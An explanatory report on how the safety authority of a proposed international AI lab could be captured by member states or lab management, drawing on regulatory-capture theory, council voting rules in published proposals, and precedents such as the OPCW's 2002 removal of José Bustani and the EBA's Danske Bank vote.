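# Capture of an International AI Lab's Safety Authority by Member States and by Lab Management

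## What would an international AI lab's safety authority do, and who would want to bend it?

An international AI laboratory would be a research organisation that several governments found, fund and oversee together to build advanced AI systems. The idea comes from large scientific projects such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments set up in 1954 because none of them could afford the machines alone. A council of member states runs CERN. Each state has one vote and decisions need a simple majority, according to an essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, on whether AI needs something similar. Cost is also an argument for sharing an AI laboratory. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that the first three years would cost 30 to 35 billion euros, most of it for data centres.

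The other common argument is that one shared project could replace a race between rival ones. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes some plans that would also give the project a monopoly, making the same work illegal for anyone else. The precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under a single international authority but never took effect.

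No joint lab of this kind is operating as of December 2026. The nearest thing to one is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December to pool public computing capacity and private investment and create a research lab. Private backers have pledged 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so nobody there has yet had to decide whether a dangerous model may go ahead.

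Governments have also shown interest in overseeing labs they don't own. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An overseer inside a government-owned lab is in a more awkward position, because it may have to refuse the governments that founded and fund it.

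### Who can stop a training run?

The lab's member states are the governments that found it, fund it and vote on its council, the governing board. Management means the director and senior staff, who run the work and answer for its results. The safety authority is the body inside the lab that can refuse or halt a training run, a deployment or a release on safety grounds. A training run is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Deployment puts the model to use. Release can go as far as publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which nobody can then take back.

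Most plans for a joint lab are vague about the safety authority, and some leave it out. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move to stronger models only after proving the first ones safe. Otherwise, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. The paper also calls for methods of aborting a run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities, but it does not name a body to decide when to abort or a rule by which governments would vote on it. Presumably the people running the research would judge whether it was safe.

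Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more concrete about votes, though its author presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) It bases the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Private companies would build the AI under contract, and a board of governors would vote by share of investment, with 52% for the United States. "Major decisions" would need a two-thirds majority, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to set on the document that describes how it should behave. Halting a training run is not on the list. On a plain reading, a halt would fall to an ordinary majority or to the contractor, within whatever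 "responsible scaling policy" the members had agreed. The paper assigns nobody to apply that policy. Such policies, which several AI companies already have, fix in advance the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability.

The Forethought plan would also give the leaders of the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought includes these in case the United States tries to seize the project, which is a reasonable worry, but the leaders could also use them to stop a run without any safety finding.

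CFG comes closer to proposing a safety authority. A Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would help the lab's leadership write a safety and security framework, and would share responsibility with the director of security for making sure staff follow it. A Member Representative Board of national political representatives would give final approval to the framework and have ultimate control of the lab, while leadership would keep full autonomy over daily decisions. Who decides whether to stop a training run in its third month would therefore depend on whether that counts as a daily decision or a strategic one.

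CFG deliberately chose politicians for the top board. It argues that AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would only invite hidden influence. This is a fair point about visibility, since a minister's delegate who votes against a stop at least does so on the record. The argument is weaker on outcomes, because the delegate's vote counts whatever the motive.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest power to halt a training run, though it proposes a treaty rather than a lab. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. If a supervised run showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, a Coalition Technical Body could order it paused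 until the body judged it safe. Above the technical body would sit an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general for a four-year term and could recall that person at any time. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Even an emergency tightening of the limits would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

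Supervised runs would also need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may refuse. Together, the two rules let a single government undo a stop with its veto or cause one by withholding a signature. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that neither power would join an agreement that could act against its security interests, which is probably true. They also list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting the halt, so a joint lab might well inherit similar rules.

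In none of the four plans do experts have a power to stop a run that governments cannot reverse.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose, though, that a lab does have a safety authority, and that a large training run is halfway through. Evaluators test a saved copy of the model and find that it gives much better help with designing a pathogen than the previous model did. The lab's framework has a threshold for this. (CFG uses the same example: past a set level of ability in synthetic biology, the lab might have to add monitoring and tighten security against theft.) The results go to the authority's reviewers, who have to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and, if it has, whether the required safeguards are in place. They can ask for more tests or question the evaluators. Then they clear the run, perhaps with conditions, or stop it.

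Suppose the authority stops the training run. Thousands of expensive chips sit idle, and the director has promised the council a finished model by the summer. Management can dispute the test, offer a quick fix, or propose to continue training while engineers build the missing safeguards. Any of these replies might be correct, but the authority would have difficulty judging them because management knows more than it does. If the evaluators work for the director, the director sees their results first and has a say in which tests they run and how they word the findings. Under Forethought's plan, a contractor with a commercial interest in the result would supply the evidence. Chatham House sees a related problem in that a public institute studying other companies' models would depend on those companies to tell it how the models work.

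The director or the authority itself then informs the council, and delegates consult their ministries. Some governments support the stop and others ask for a review. Depending on the statute, the council can uphold the decision, overturn it, or express disapproval without acting formally. If the council also decides whether to reappoint the head of the authority, its disapproval may be enough to sway the authority.

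### False stops and false clearances

The authority can err by blocking work that met the safety standard (a false stop) or by approving work that did not (a false clearance). Both errors are defined by the standard, not by the outcome, so approving a model that fell short of the standard is a false clearance even if the model never harms anyone.

Even an honest authority will make both mistakes, because the tests are imperfect. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that some capabilities of current models are discovered only after millions of people have used them. Loose standards make things worse. The draft treaty would let a body pause a run over "worrisome" behaviour, which allows it to be careful when the evidence is thin, but a government that wants a run stopped for other reasons could use the same standard.

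A false clearance can be irreversible if the weights get out or people lose control of the system, whereas a false stop wastes money and time. How much the lost time matters depends on who else is building. If the lab has a legal monopoly, as MAGIC would, nobody can lawfully overtake it during a pause. Forethought counts the ability to pause for even a few months among the main benefits of a monopoly. CFG's lab would have no such protection. It is meant to make Europe more competitive while American companies spend heavily on the same technology, and every month of delay would widen the gap it was created to close. The pressure for clearance would probably be heavier there.

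What a member state wants from the authority depends on whose project is under review. Suppose a company from country A is training a model for the lab in a data centre on A's soil, and the model would make the products of country B's national AI company obsolete. B gains from a delay, and safety is the most respectable reason to ask for one. Six months later, a programme based in B comes up for review, and B's delegate complains that the evaluators are being overcautious. B can take both positions without changing its view of the dangers of AI.

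CFG anticipates a mild version of this when it warns that countries with too much say over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. Between the United States and China the stakes would be strategic as well as commercial, and an inspector from one country could slow the other down by withholding a signature. A government that has fallen behind might want everyone's runs stopped while it catches up. Profit-sharing should discourage false stops, because under Forethought's plan members earn returns in proportion to their investment, so each of them loses something when the authority stops a run. But it also gives the whole council a reason to prefer clearance.

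Management usually wants the safety authority to clear runs quickly, and its preference is steadier than the member states', because the director answers for results and a stopped run produces none. But a director might welcome a stop that ends an unpopular programme or provides an honourable excuse for a failing one.

Chatham House is fairly optimistic about preventing capture by member states. In its view, CERN's broad membership protects the laboratory from special interests, and giving each member one vote keeps any single state from abusing its position. The rule does limit what one state can do in a formal vote. But CERN's members seldom have a national company that stands to gain or lose from a particle physics experiment, so the arrangement has not faced the temptation that an AI lab would create every few months. The voting rule also does not stop a director from controlling what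 the safety authority sees.

Capture is the repeated and deliberate bending of the authority's decisions toward another party's interest. A single decision that suits a government or the director does not prove capture, even if the decision was mistaken, because it may have been made honestly.

### Why the evidence has to come from other institutions

There is no international AI lab to study, so people who design AI institutions reason from older ones. *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and 59 existing or past institutions that could serve as models. The useful comparisons for studying capture are bodies in which experts can say no, managers want the work to proceed, and funders have their own interests. Trade tribunals, space agencies, regulators and the safety teams of AI companies each have some of these features. They can show that a certain kind of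 pressure bends expert judgement, and how, but not how often this would happen in an international AI lab.

The comparison is weakest on speed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a favourite model for AI governance, was founded in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger powers of verification in 1997. *International AI Institutions* notes that critics doubt there will be forty years to develop a similar body for AI. Individual decisions would also have to be faster. A year-long appeal may be tolerable in a trade dispute, but in the middle of a training run it would amount to stopping the run.

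Secrecy is a second difficulty. Trade tribunals publish their reasoning, and space accidents usually lead to a public inquiry. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, under non-disclosure agreements that could be enforced with prison. Forethought also wants very strong information security. Such secrecy is justified, since a stolen model could be as dangerous as a badly built one. But safeguards that work elsewhere because journalists, courts or rival experts can read the records might do very little inside such a lab.

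Bias in the safety authority's decisions could also be hard to detect because there may be so few of them. A drug regulator rules on many similar applications, so a statistician can check whether it treats foreign companies more harshly than domestic ones. A joint AI lab might start only a few very large runs a year, each for a model unlike the last. If the authority stopped two of five runs, and both belonged to the same country's programme, the reason could be bias or it could be that both models were unsafe. It might take years of further decisions to tell which.

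## What counts as capture, and what would prove it?

The idea of capture comes from the study of American regulators. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) traces much of it to an 1892 letter. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. The letter became core evidence for the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) helped found the theory that agencies drift from protecting the public toward protecting the firms they regulate.

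The economist George Stigler made the theory more sweeping in 1971, writing that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He argued that established firms want rules because rules keep competitors out, and his examples included weight limits for trucks and licences for occupations. On this view, capture is how regulation normally works, and the obvious remedy is less regulation. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, credits the argument with helping to deregulate American air travel, trucking and long-distance calls.

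Capture theory was more influential than its evidence justified. Stigler recommended inferring the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. But every regulation redistributes income, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Olney's letter is also weak evidence, because it records what one lawyer expected of the commission rather than what the commission did.

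### Three tests

Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter definition. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
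- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that a group had a motive to influence a decision, or benefited from it, doesn't prove capture. Nearly everyone affected by a decision has a motive, and a benefit could come from a mistake, from coincidence or from a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their tests will miss some real capture, because they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. Wallach finds the definition exceptionally demanding. Even the best candidate, the former Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, doesn't clearly meet it.

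The definition can cover governments as well as companies. Carpenter and Moss write about industry because most cases involve it, but they allow other interests, such as labour unions, to take its place in the definition.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public benefits less from regulation than it should, but still more than it would from no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing the agency. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, gives a formula for this. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η, and strong if it is less than η. With benefits of 100, costs of 30 and η at zero, a loss of 20 is weak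 capture and a loss of 80 is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

It might be less rare in an AI lab, because C depends on which decisions go wrong as well as on how many. A safety authority could give way on a dozen minor matters and still be well worth having, but giving way once on publishing the weights of a dangerous model could do more harm than all the good it had done. Because there are so few large decisions, it would also be reckless to wait for a repeated pattern before investigating.

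Stigler worried about regulation that shuts out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They point to federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, declared state mortgage laws inapplicable to the banks they supervised, and to banks that arranged to fall under the most lenient regulator. They think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the kind Stigler described. An international lab could suffer from both. A government that used the safety authority to hold back a rival's programme would be seeking something like Stigler's entry barrier, and the result would be false stops, while corrosive capture would produce false clearances.

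### Cases that looked like capture

Several famous examples of capture have not held up under closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, supposedly to please established stations. Moss and Carpenter report that the evidence for this explanation is "essentially zero". Listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision, and according to Wallach, some of the strongest support for expansion came from broadcasters.

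The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, is a harder case because some of its officials did take bribes and improper gifts. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan nevertheless concluded that industry influence was only part of the explanation. Voters and elected politicians also wanted more oil and gas, and had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. In mine safety, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed what the regulator did, beyond any influence from the mining companies.

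An AI lab's safety authority could approve too much for the same reason as in these cases. If the council openly wants fast results, the authority may make lax decisions without any secret pressure from the director, and replacing the director would not fix the problem.

Accusations of capture can also be a tactic. Wallach argues that they let people present a charge of bad faith as neutral social science and avoid explaining what is wrong with the policy. Richard Posner, the judge and legal scholar, has suggested retiring the term. That seems excessive, but a delegate could easily call the authority captured whenever it clears another country's model.

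### How a regulator gives way

The oldest explanation for capture is reward. An agency may depend on the regulated firms for money, or its staff may hope to work for them. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, notes that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. This is better evidence that regulators can get such jobs than that the prospect changes their decisions, and Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, consider the evidence for this "revolving door" weak. In a joint lab, the reward might be a senior post at home for an official on loan from a ministry, or a place on the next big research project.

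Threats can work on people who can't be bribed. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who wants re-election and so, without threats, would choose good policies in all circumstances. When pressure groups can harass the policymaker, good policies survive in only some circumstances, so an honest and able leader may adopt bad ones. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) combines threats with bribes and shows that punishment also makes public office less attractive, so fewer able people seek it. A government that could cut the authority's budget or campaign against its head might therefore damage its recruitment as well as its decisions.

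Kwak is more interested in regulators who sincerely come to agree with the firms. He calls this cultural capture, and argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. Experiments support the effects of group and status. Participants sorted into arbitrary groups give more money to fellow members, and participants labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers from others, although the labels were effectively random. It is less certain how much these effects influence regulators. Kwak admits that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, since people always have several reasons for their beliefs.

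He describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator as part of a group it kept on site, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The safety authority's reviewers would also share a building with the people they check, and many would have the same training and friends.

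Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, however, a shared outlook counts as capture only if the regulated party set out to create it. Reviewers who gradually start to think like their colleagues, without anyone intending it, are therefore not captured. But their false clearances would be just as dangerous, so a lab needs protection against this drift too.

Information can also be a means of capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that interest groups exploit an agency's duty to consider every submission by flooding the agency with complex material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups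 cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce this kind of capture. But they studied only public comments, and a lab's management would send its technical files to the authority privately.

### Accepting the lab's own data

Agrell and Gautier describe a form of capture that needs no bribe, threat or friendship. Their model has a government, a regulator and a firm, and only the firm knows whether its costs are high or low. If the government can't tell, an efficient firm can pass for an inefficient one and keep the difference in cost.

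The government therefore pays the regulator to investigate. An investigation costs the regulator m and produces a signal whose accuracy, μ, ranges from one half (a coin toss) to one (certainty). The firm can produce a less accurate signal at no cost. The government sees that a signal has arrived but can't tell how accurate it is or who produced it. So the regulator passes on the firm's signal and saves m, and the firm keeps more of its hidden profit, without any deal between them.

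Agrell and Gautier give an example of this problem from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. In 1974 it relied on industry consultants who estimated that its rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, would cost a billion dollars. The rule actually cost between 228 and 278 million dollars.

The model applies directly to an AI lab. Management's evaluators offer the authority finished test results, which saves it weeks of work, and the council receives a report with the authority's name on it. If management knowingly chose the less revealing tests, it acted with intent even though the authority suspected nothing. The model also suggests a reason for the authority to keep its own testers even if it seldom uses them. In the model, the firm volunteers information only because the regulator could otherwise get more accurate information itself. But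 better information costs money, and Agrell and Gautier note that a government may prefer to tolerate soft capture.

### What has happened in AI policy so far

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts which of these mechanisms AI companies use. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, followed by advocacy such as lobbying (13), influence through academia (10) and information management (9). Influence through status and influence through the media each came up in 7. One interviewee mentioned information overload.

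Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Most feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. This fits corrosive capture much better than Stigler's theory. The sample is small, and the interviews record what well-placed people believed almost three years ago, before there was much regulation to capture.

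*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 articles published around the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get around existing laws. The count is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but it doesn't pass Carpenter and Moss's tests, because a self-serving argument against regulation can appear in the press without changing any rule.

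Neither study concerns a safety body inside a lab, but the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues describe would be easier there. One former congressional staffer told them that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else. A lab's management could do the same, especially in front of the council.

### Why not keep everyone out?

*The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) argues against forbidding contact with the regulated party, despite the risks, because close contact also brings information, often of a kind that regulators can't get otherwise. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of sanctions. One researcher put the total at about 900,000 reports. Reiss can't show that the reports caused the fall in fatal accidents, but it is hard to believe that a more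 hostile agency would have learned as much.

Closeness to industry has also undermined enforcement at the same agency, the FAA. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes turned out to be in breach of a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the alarm as early as 2003, but nothing happened because a more senior inspector was close to the airline's management. Agency staff even warned Southwest of coming inspections. Reiss thinks more research is needed on when closeness between regulators and industry helps and when it harms. One difference between these two cases is that the reporting programme brought information to the regulator under published rules, whereas the friendship gave the airline private favours.

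*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model in which capture means that an interest group spends resources to shift the regulator's preferences. Some of this effort is pure rent-seeking, which only changes the regulator's mind, but some also produces information that reduces uncertainty and improves the policy. The group would have less reason to produce that information if the regulator could not be moved. A government therefore generally does better with a regulator who starts out more opposed to the group than the government is, but whom the group can win over by work that improves the decision, than with one who shares the government's views and is immune to capture.

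For the lab, this would mean appointing a head of the authority who is more sceptical of management than the council is, and who can be swayed by a well-designed experiment but not by hospitality or a promotion. There are two reasons for caution. A lab can order its managers to hand over test results, so it has less need to tempt them with influence, although orders are a poor way to get experiments that nobody has thought of yet. And a head who leans toward stopping will make more false stops, which would suit a government that wants a rival's programme delayed.

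### When a government gives the orders

Carpenter and Moss's tests need some changes for a body inside the organisation it checks. The lab's written safety standard can stand in for the public interest. This avoids much of the argument over what the public interest is, since the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The substitution works only if the standard is precise and nobody skewed it during drafting. The shift to be proved is then a gap between what the authority decided and what the standard required on the evidence available at the time.

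Management's intent is harder to judge because managers have to deal with the authority every day. A director who argues openly for clearance and provides complete data is doing their job. Hiding a bad result or threatening a reviewer's career is an attempt at capture, and becomes capture if it repeatedly works.

Capture by a government is even harder to identify. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the government at the top wants the truth and the firm at the bottom wants to hide it. A member state would be in both positions, because it would legitimately oversee the authority while sponsoring a project that the authority might stop. An instruction from a government could therefore be either ordinary political control or capture.

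Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation through elected institutions is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency begins itself, because voters have had a say. By the same reasoning, a council that votes publicly to loosen the standard for all future models is exercising political control, however unwise the vote. So is a council that uses a power in its statute to overturn a stop, because the authority's finding stays on the record and the council answers for the result. It would be different if one government privately told the head of the authority what to find.

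The comparison with voters is limited because delegates answer to their own governments, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm may live in countries with no seat on the council. A majority can also present a favour as a general rule, for instance by changing the standard halfway through a review to fit one model.

The most difficult case is a government request that may be justified. Suppose a government's intelligence service believes that a foreign agent has tampered with a commercial rival's training run. The government asks the authority to stop the run immediately but doesn't reveal its source. A temporary pause might be sensible, but the authority can't tell whether the standard requires a longer stop until it has evidence it can examine. If the government refuses to provide any, and makes similar requests whenever that rival is ahead, the evidence of capture becomes much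 stronger.

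## How can member states turn a safety veto to their own ends?

A member state may push for an unjustified stop to obstruct a rival's project or an unjustified clearance to shield its own. Obstruction is usually easier because one refusal at the right moment can delay a rival's project by several months, whereas a state shielding its own project needs a clearance at every checkpoint, even if the test results get worse. An obstructive stop can also look just like an honest one, a problem trade tribunals have faced in disputes over import bans.

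A government can pursue either purpose in several ways. It can use its vote on the council or trade it, for instance by backing another member's programme in return for silence about its own. It can try to remove the head of the authority, or make it known that it could. If some of the reviewers are officials on loan from national ministries, it can instruct its own nationals, and it decides what job they return to. A large contributor can threaten to withhold its money or to leave. A government can also put pressure on the lab's director, who may pass it on as if it were a scheduling matter.

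### Who can block what

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes. The nine founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The eight founders besides the United States share 15% of the equity, and the rest goes to later investors and to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) and two thirds of the votes.

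The United States can therefore pass any ordinary decision alone, and nobody can pass one without it. It can also block any major decision, because all the other members together have only 48%. Any four founders can block a major decision too, since their refusal leaves only five in favour. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, four of them together hold just 7.5% of the equity.

Whether a blocking power helps with obstruction or with shielding depends on what happens when a vote fails.

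| Question before the council | If it is an ordinary decision | If it is a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| Should the lab release this model? | The United States decides alone | The United States, or any four founders, can prevent the release |
| Should this training run stop? | The United States decides alone | The United States, or any four founders, can keep the run going |
| Should the council overturn the authority's stop? | The United States decides alone | The United States, or any four founders, can keep the stop in force |

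Forethought treats releases as major decisions, which makes them easy to obstruct. Four founding members whose companies compete with the lab's contractor could block the release of a safe model indefinitely, or until they got something in return. If the council treats a halt as an ordinary decision, the United States could stop any training run, or keep one going against the wishes of every other member.

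Requiring a supermajority to halt a run would also let four small founders keep a dangerous run going, because a high threshold favors whatever happens by default. A lab that worries more about false clearances than about false stops should therefore let the authority stop a run without a vote and require a supermajority to overturn the stop. This would make a false stop harder to undo.

Small drafting details can change these results. Companies can buy equity in Forethought's project but get no votes. If they bought all of the 23% set aside for later investors, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The only remaining check on the United States would be the requirement that six founders agree, which Forethought's draft treaty text leaves out. This is probably an oversight, since the plan is meant to put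 real limits on American power over the most important decisions. But under the draft, the United States might be able to release a model against the wishes of every other member.

The time limit on a veto also matters. At Intelsat, on which the plan is modelled, important decisions at first needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), so at least some Europeans had to agree. After sixty days the extra share fell to 8.5%, and the Americans no longer needed any European support, so the Europeans could only delay a decision. In an AI lab, sixty days might be long enough to check a worrying test result, but also long enough for a national company to release its own model first.

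Founders could also block a model without voting. Forethought proposes, if technically feasible, encrypting the model's weights, dividing them among the founders, and requiring six to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Like the kill switches, this is a precaution against an American seizure, but any four founders could keep a rival from using a finished model by withholding their agreement.

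### The removal of José Bustani

A government that can't win votes on individual models might try to replace the head of the safety authority. The best-documented precedent comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects weapons stockpiles and chemical plants under a treaty in force since 1997. Its first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states unanimously gave him a second four-year term, which was to run until May 2005.

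By early 2002 the United States wanted to remove Bustani. He described the campaign in letters to foreign ministers, which he attached to the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). In January, American officials asked Brazil to recall him, although he did not work for the Brazilian government. Brazil refused. In February an American diplomat told two members of his staff that he should leave within thirty days to avoid damage to his reputation. The United States then asked him directly to resign, although the treaty forbids the director-general to take instructions from any government.

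The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) cites an OPCW official who said Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. This led to speculation that other countries supported his removal to save the budget.

It is still unclear how much of the American case was justified. Washington accused Bustani of mismanaging money, demoralising the staff and taking on inappropriate roles, including in Iraq. Bustani replied that the auditors had found no mismanagement, that the OPCW was short of money because members had set its budget too low and paid late, and that Americans nominated by their own government had always run its finances. *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2002) reports that he believed the real reason was his effort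 to bring Iraq into the treaty, and that a State Department official called this claim silly. One independent critic, Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, thought the American campaign was ham-fisted but also found much wrong with the OPCW's management and transparency.

In March the United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and eighteen abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all the council's members, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against. The United States then called a special session of all the member states. Decisions there needed only two thirds of those present and voting, so abstentions didn't count. Bustani warned governments about the difference beforehand. On 22 April they dismissed him with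 immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The 48 votes to remove Bustani were 87% of those cast, but came from only a third of the 145 member states. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted no, he would have kept his job. Many of them may have wanted to avoid offending either side, but abstaining helped the United States because abstentions didn't count as votes cast.

Brazilian newspapers also reported that the United States had agreed to pay other members' overdue contributions in return for support. An American official denied it. Disarmament Diplomacy notes that some states reportedly paid their arrears in the last days or hours before the vote, which allowed them to take part. The timing at most suggests vote buying, since those states could have had their own reasons for wanting to vote.

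Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected this argument. The judges held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political. They found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and said that member states could not have "unfettered discretion" to dismiss the head of an organisation, because officials would then be vulnerable to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify removal, but only after a proper hearing before an independent and impartial body.

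The judges set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros in damages and 5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had long since replaced him. The OPCW had to pay, so the United States bore at most its usual share of the bill. Such a sum would hardly deter a government that badly wanted a more compliant safety authority.

Bustani already had two safeguards, a fixed term and a legal bar on instructions from national governments. Neither kept him in office, though the fixed term gave the tribunal a reason to rule in his favour. Making the United States abstain as an interested party would have removed only one of the 48 votes against him. A rule allowing removal only for cause, after an independent hearing, would have had a much better chance of protecting him, because Washington would have had to prove specific charges before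 he left office. The tribunal applied much the same principle, but its ruling came fifteen months after his removal. An AI lab could train and release several models in that time, so the head would need to stay in post until the hearing was over.

Even under this rule, the United States could have lost the hearing and then withheld its contributions to the OPCW until Bustani resigned. A lab could reduce this risk by collecting several years of contributions in advance.

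Bustani's dismissal is strong evidence that one large contributor can organise the removal of an international inspector. It is weaker evidence of capture, because Carpenter and Moss's tests would also require showing that the OPCW's decisions later shifted in favour of the United States.

### The Danske Bank vote

Governments' representatives can also shield one another. Between 2007 and 2015, about 200 billion euros of suspicious transactions passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. The European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that checks how national supervisors apply banking law, whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law by failing to stop them.

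The procedure resembled that of a lab in which experts review a case and a council of members decides. Staff of the European Banking Authority (EBA) investigated. A panel of the agency's chair and six national supervisors from uninvolved countries then considered whether to propose a finding. The Board of Supervisors, which included the heads of all the national authorities, made the final decision. Few of them seem to have wanted to take part in the process. The EBA's *Final minutes BoS meeting 19-20 February 2019* (2019) record that the call for panel members "did not generate any interest".

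The panel eventually proposed to find that the two supervisors had broken the law, but the board rejected the proposal on 16 April 2019. The agency kept the voting record secret until 2021, when MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reported that only France had voted in favour. Thirteen authorities, including Denmark's and Estonia's, voted against, and fourteen abstained or were absent.

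This result has a respectable explanation. The European Banking Authority set out the members' reasons in a letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019). Some members accepted that, in hindsight, there had been failings, but did not think they amounted to a breach of law. Many considered the relevant legal duties too unclear to support a finding. The head of the Danish supervisor told MLex that the size of the majority showed there had been no breach.

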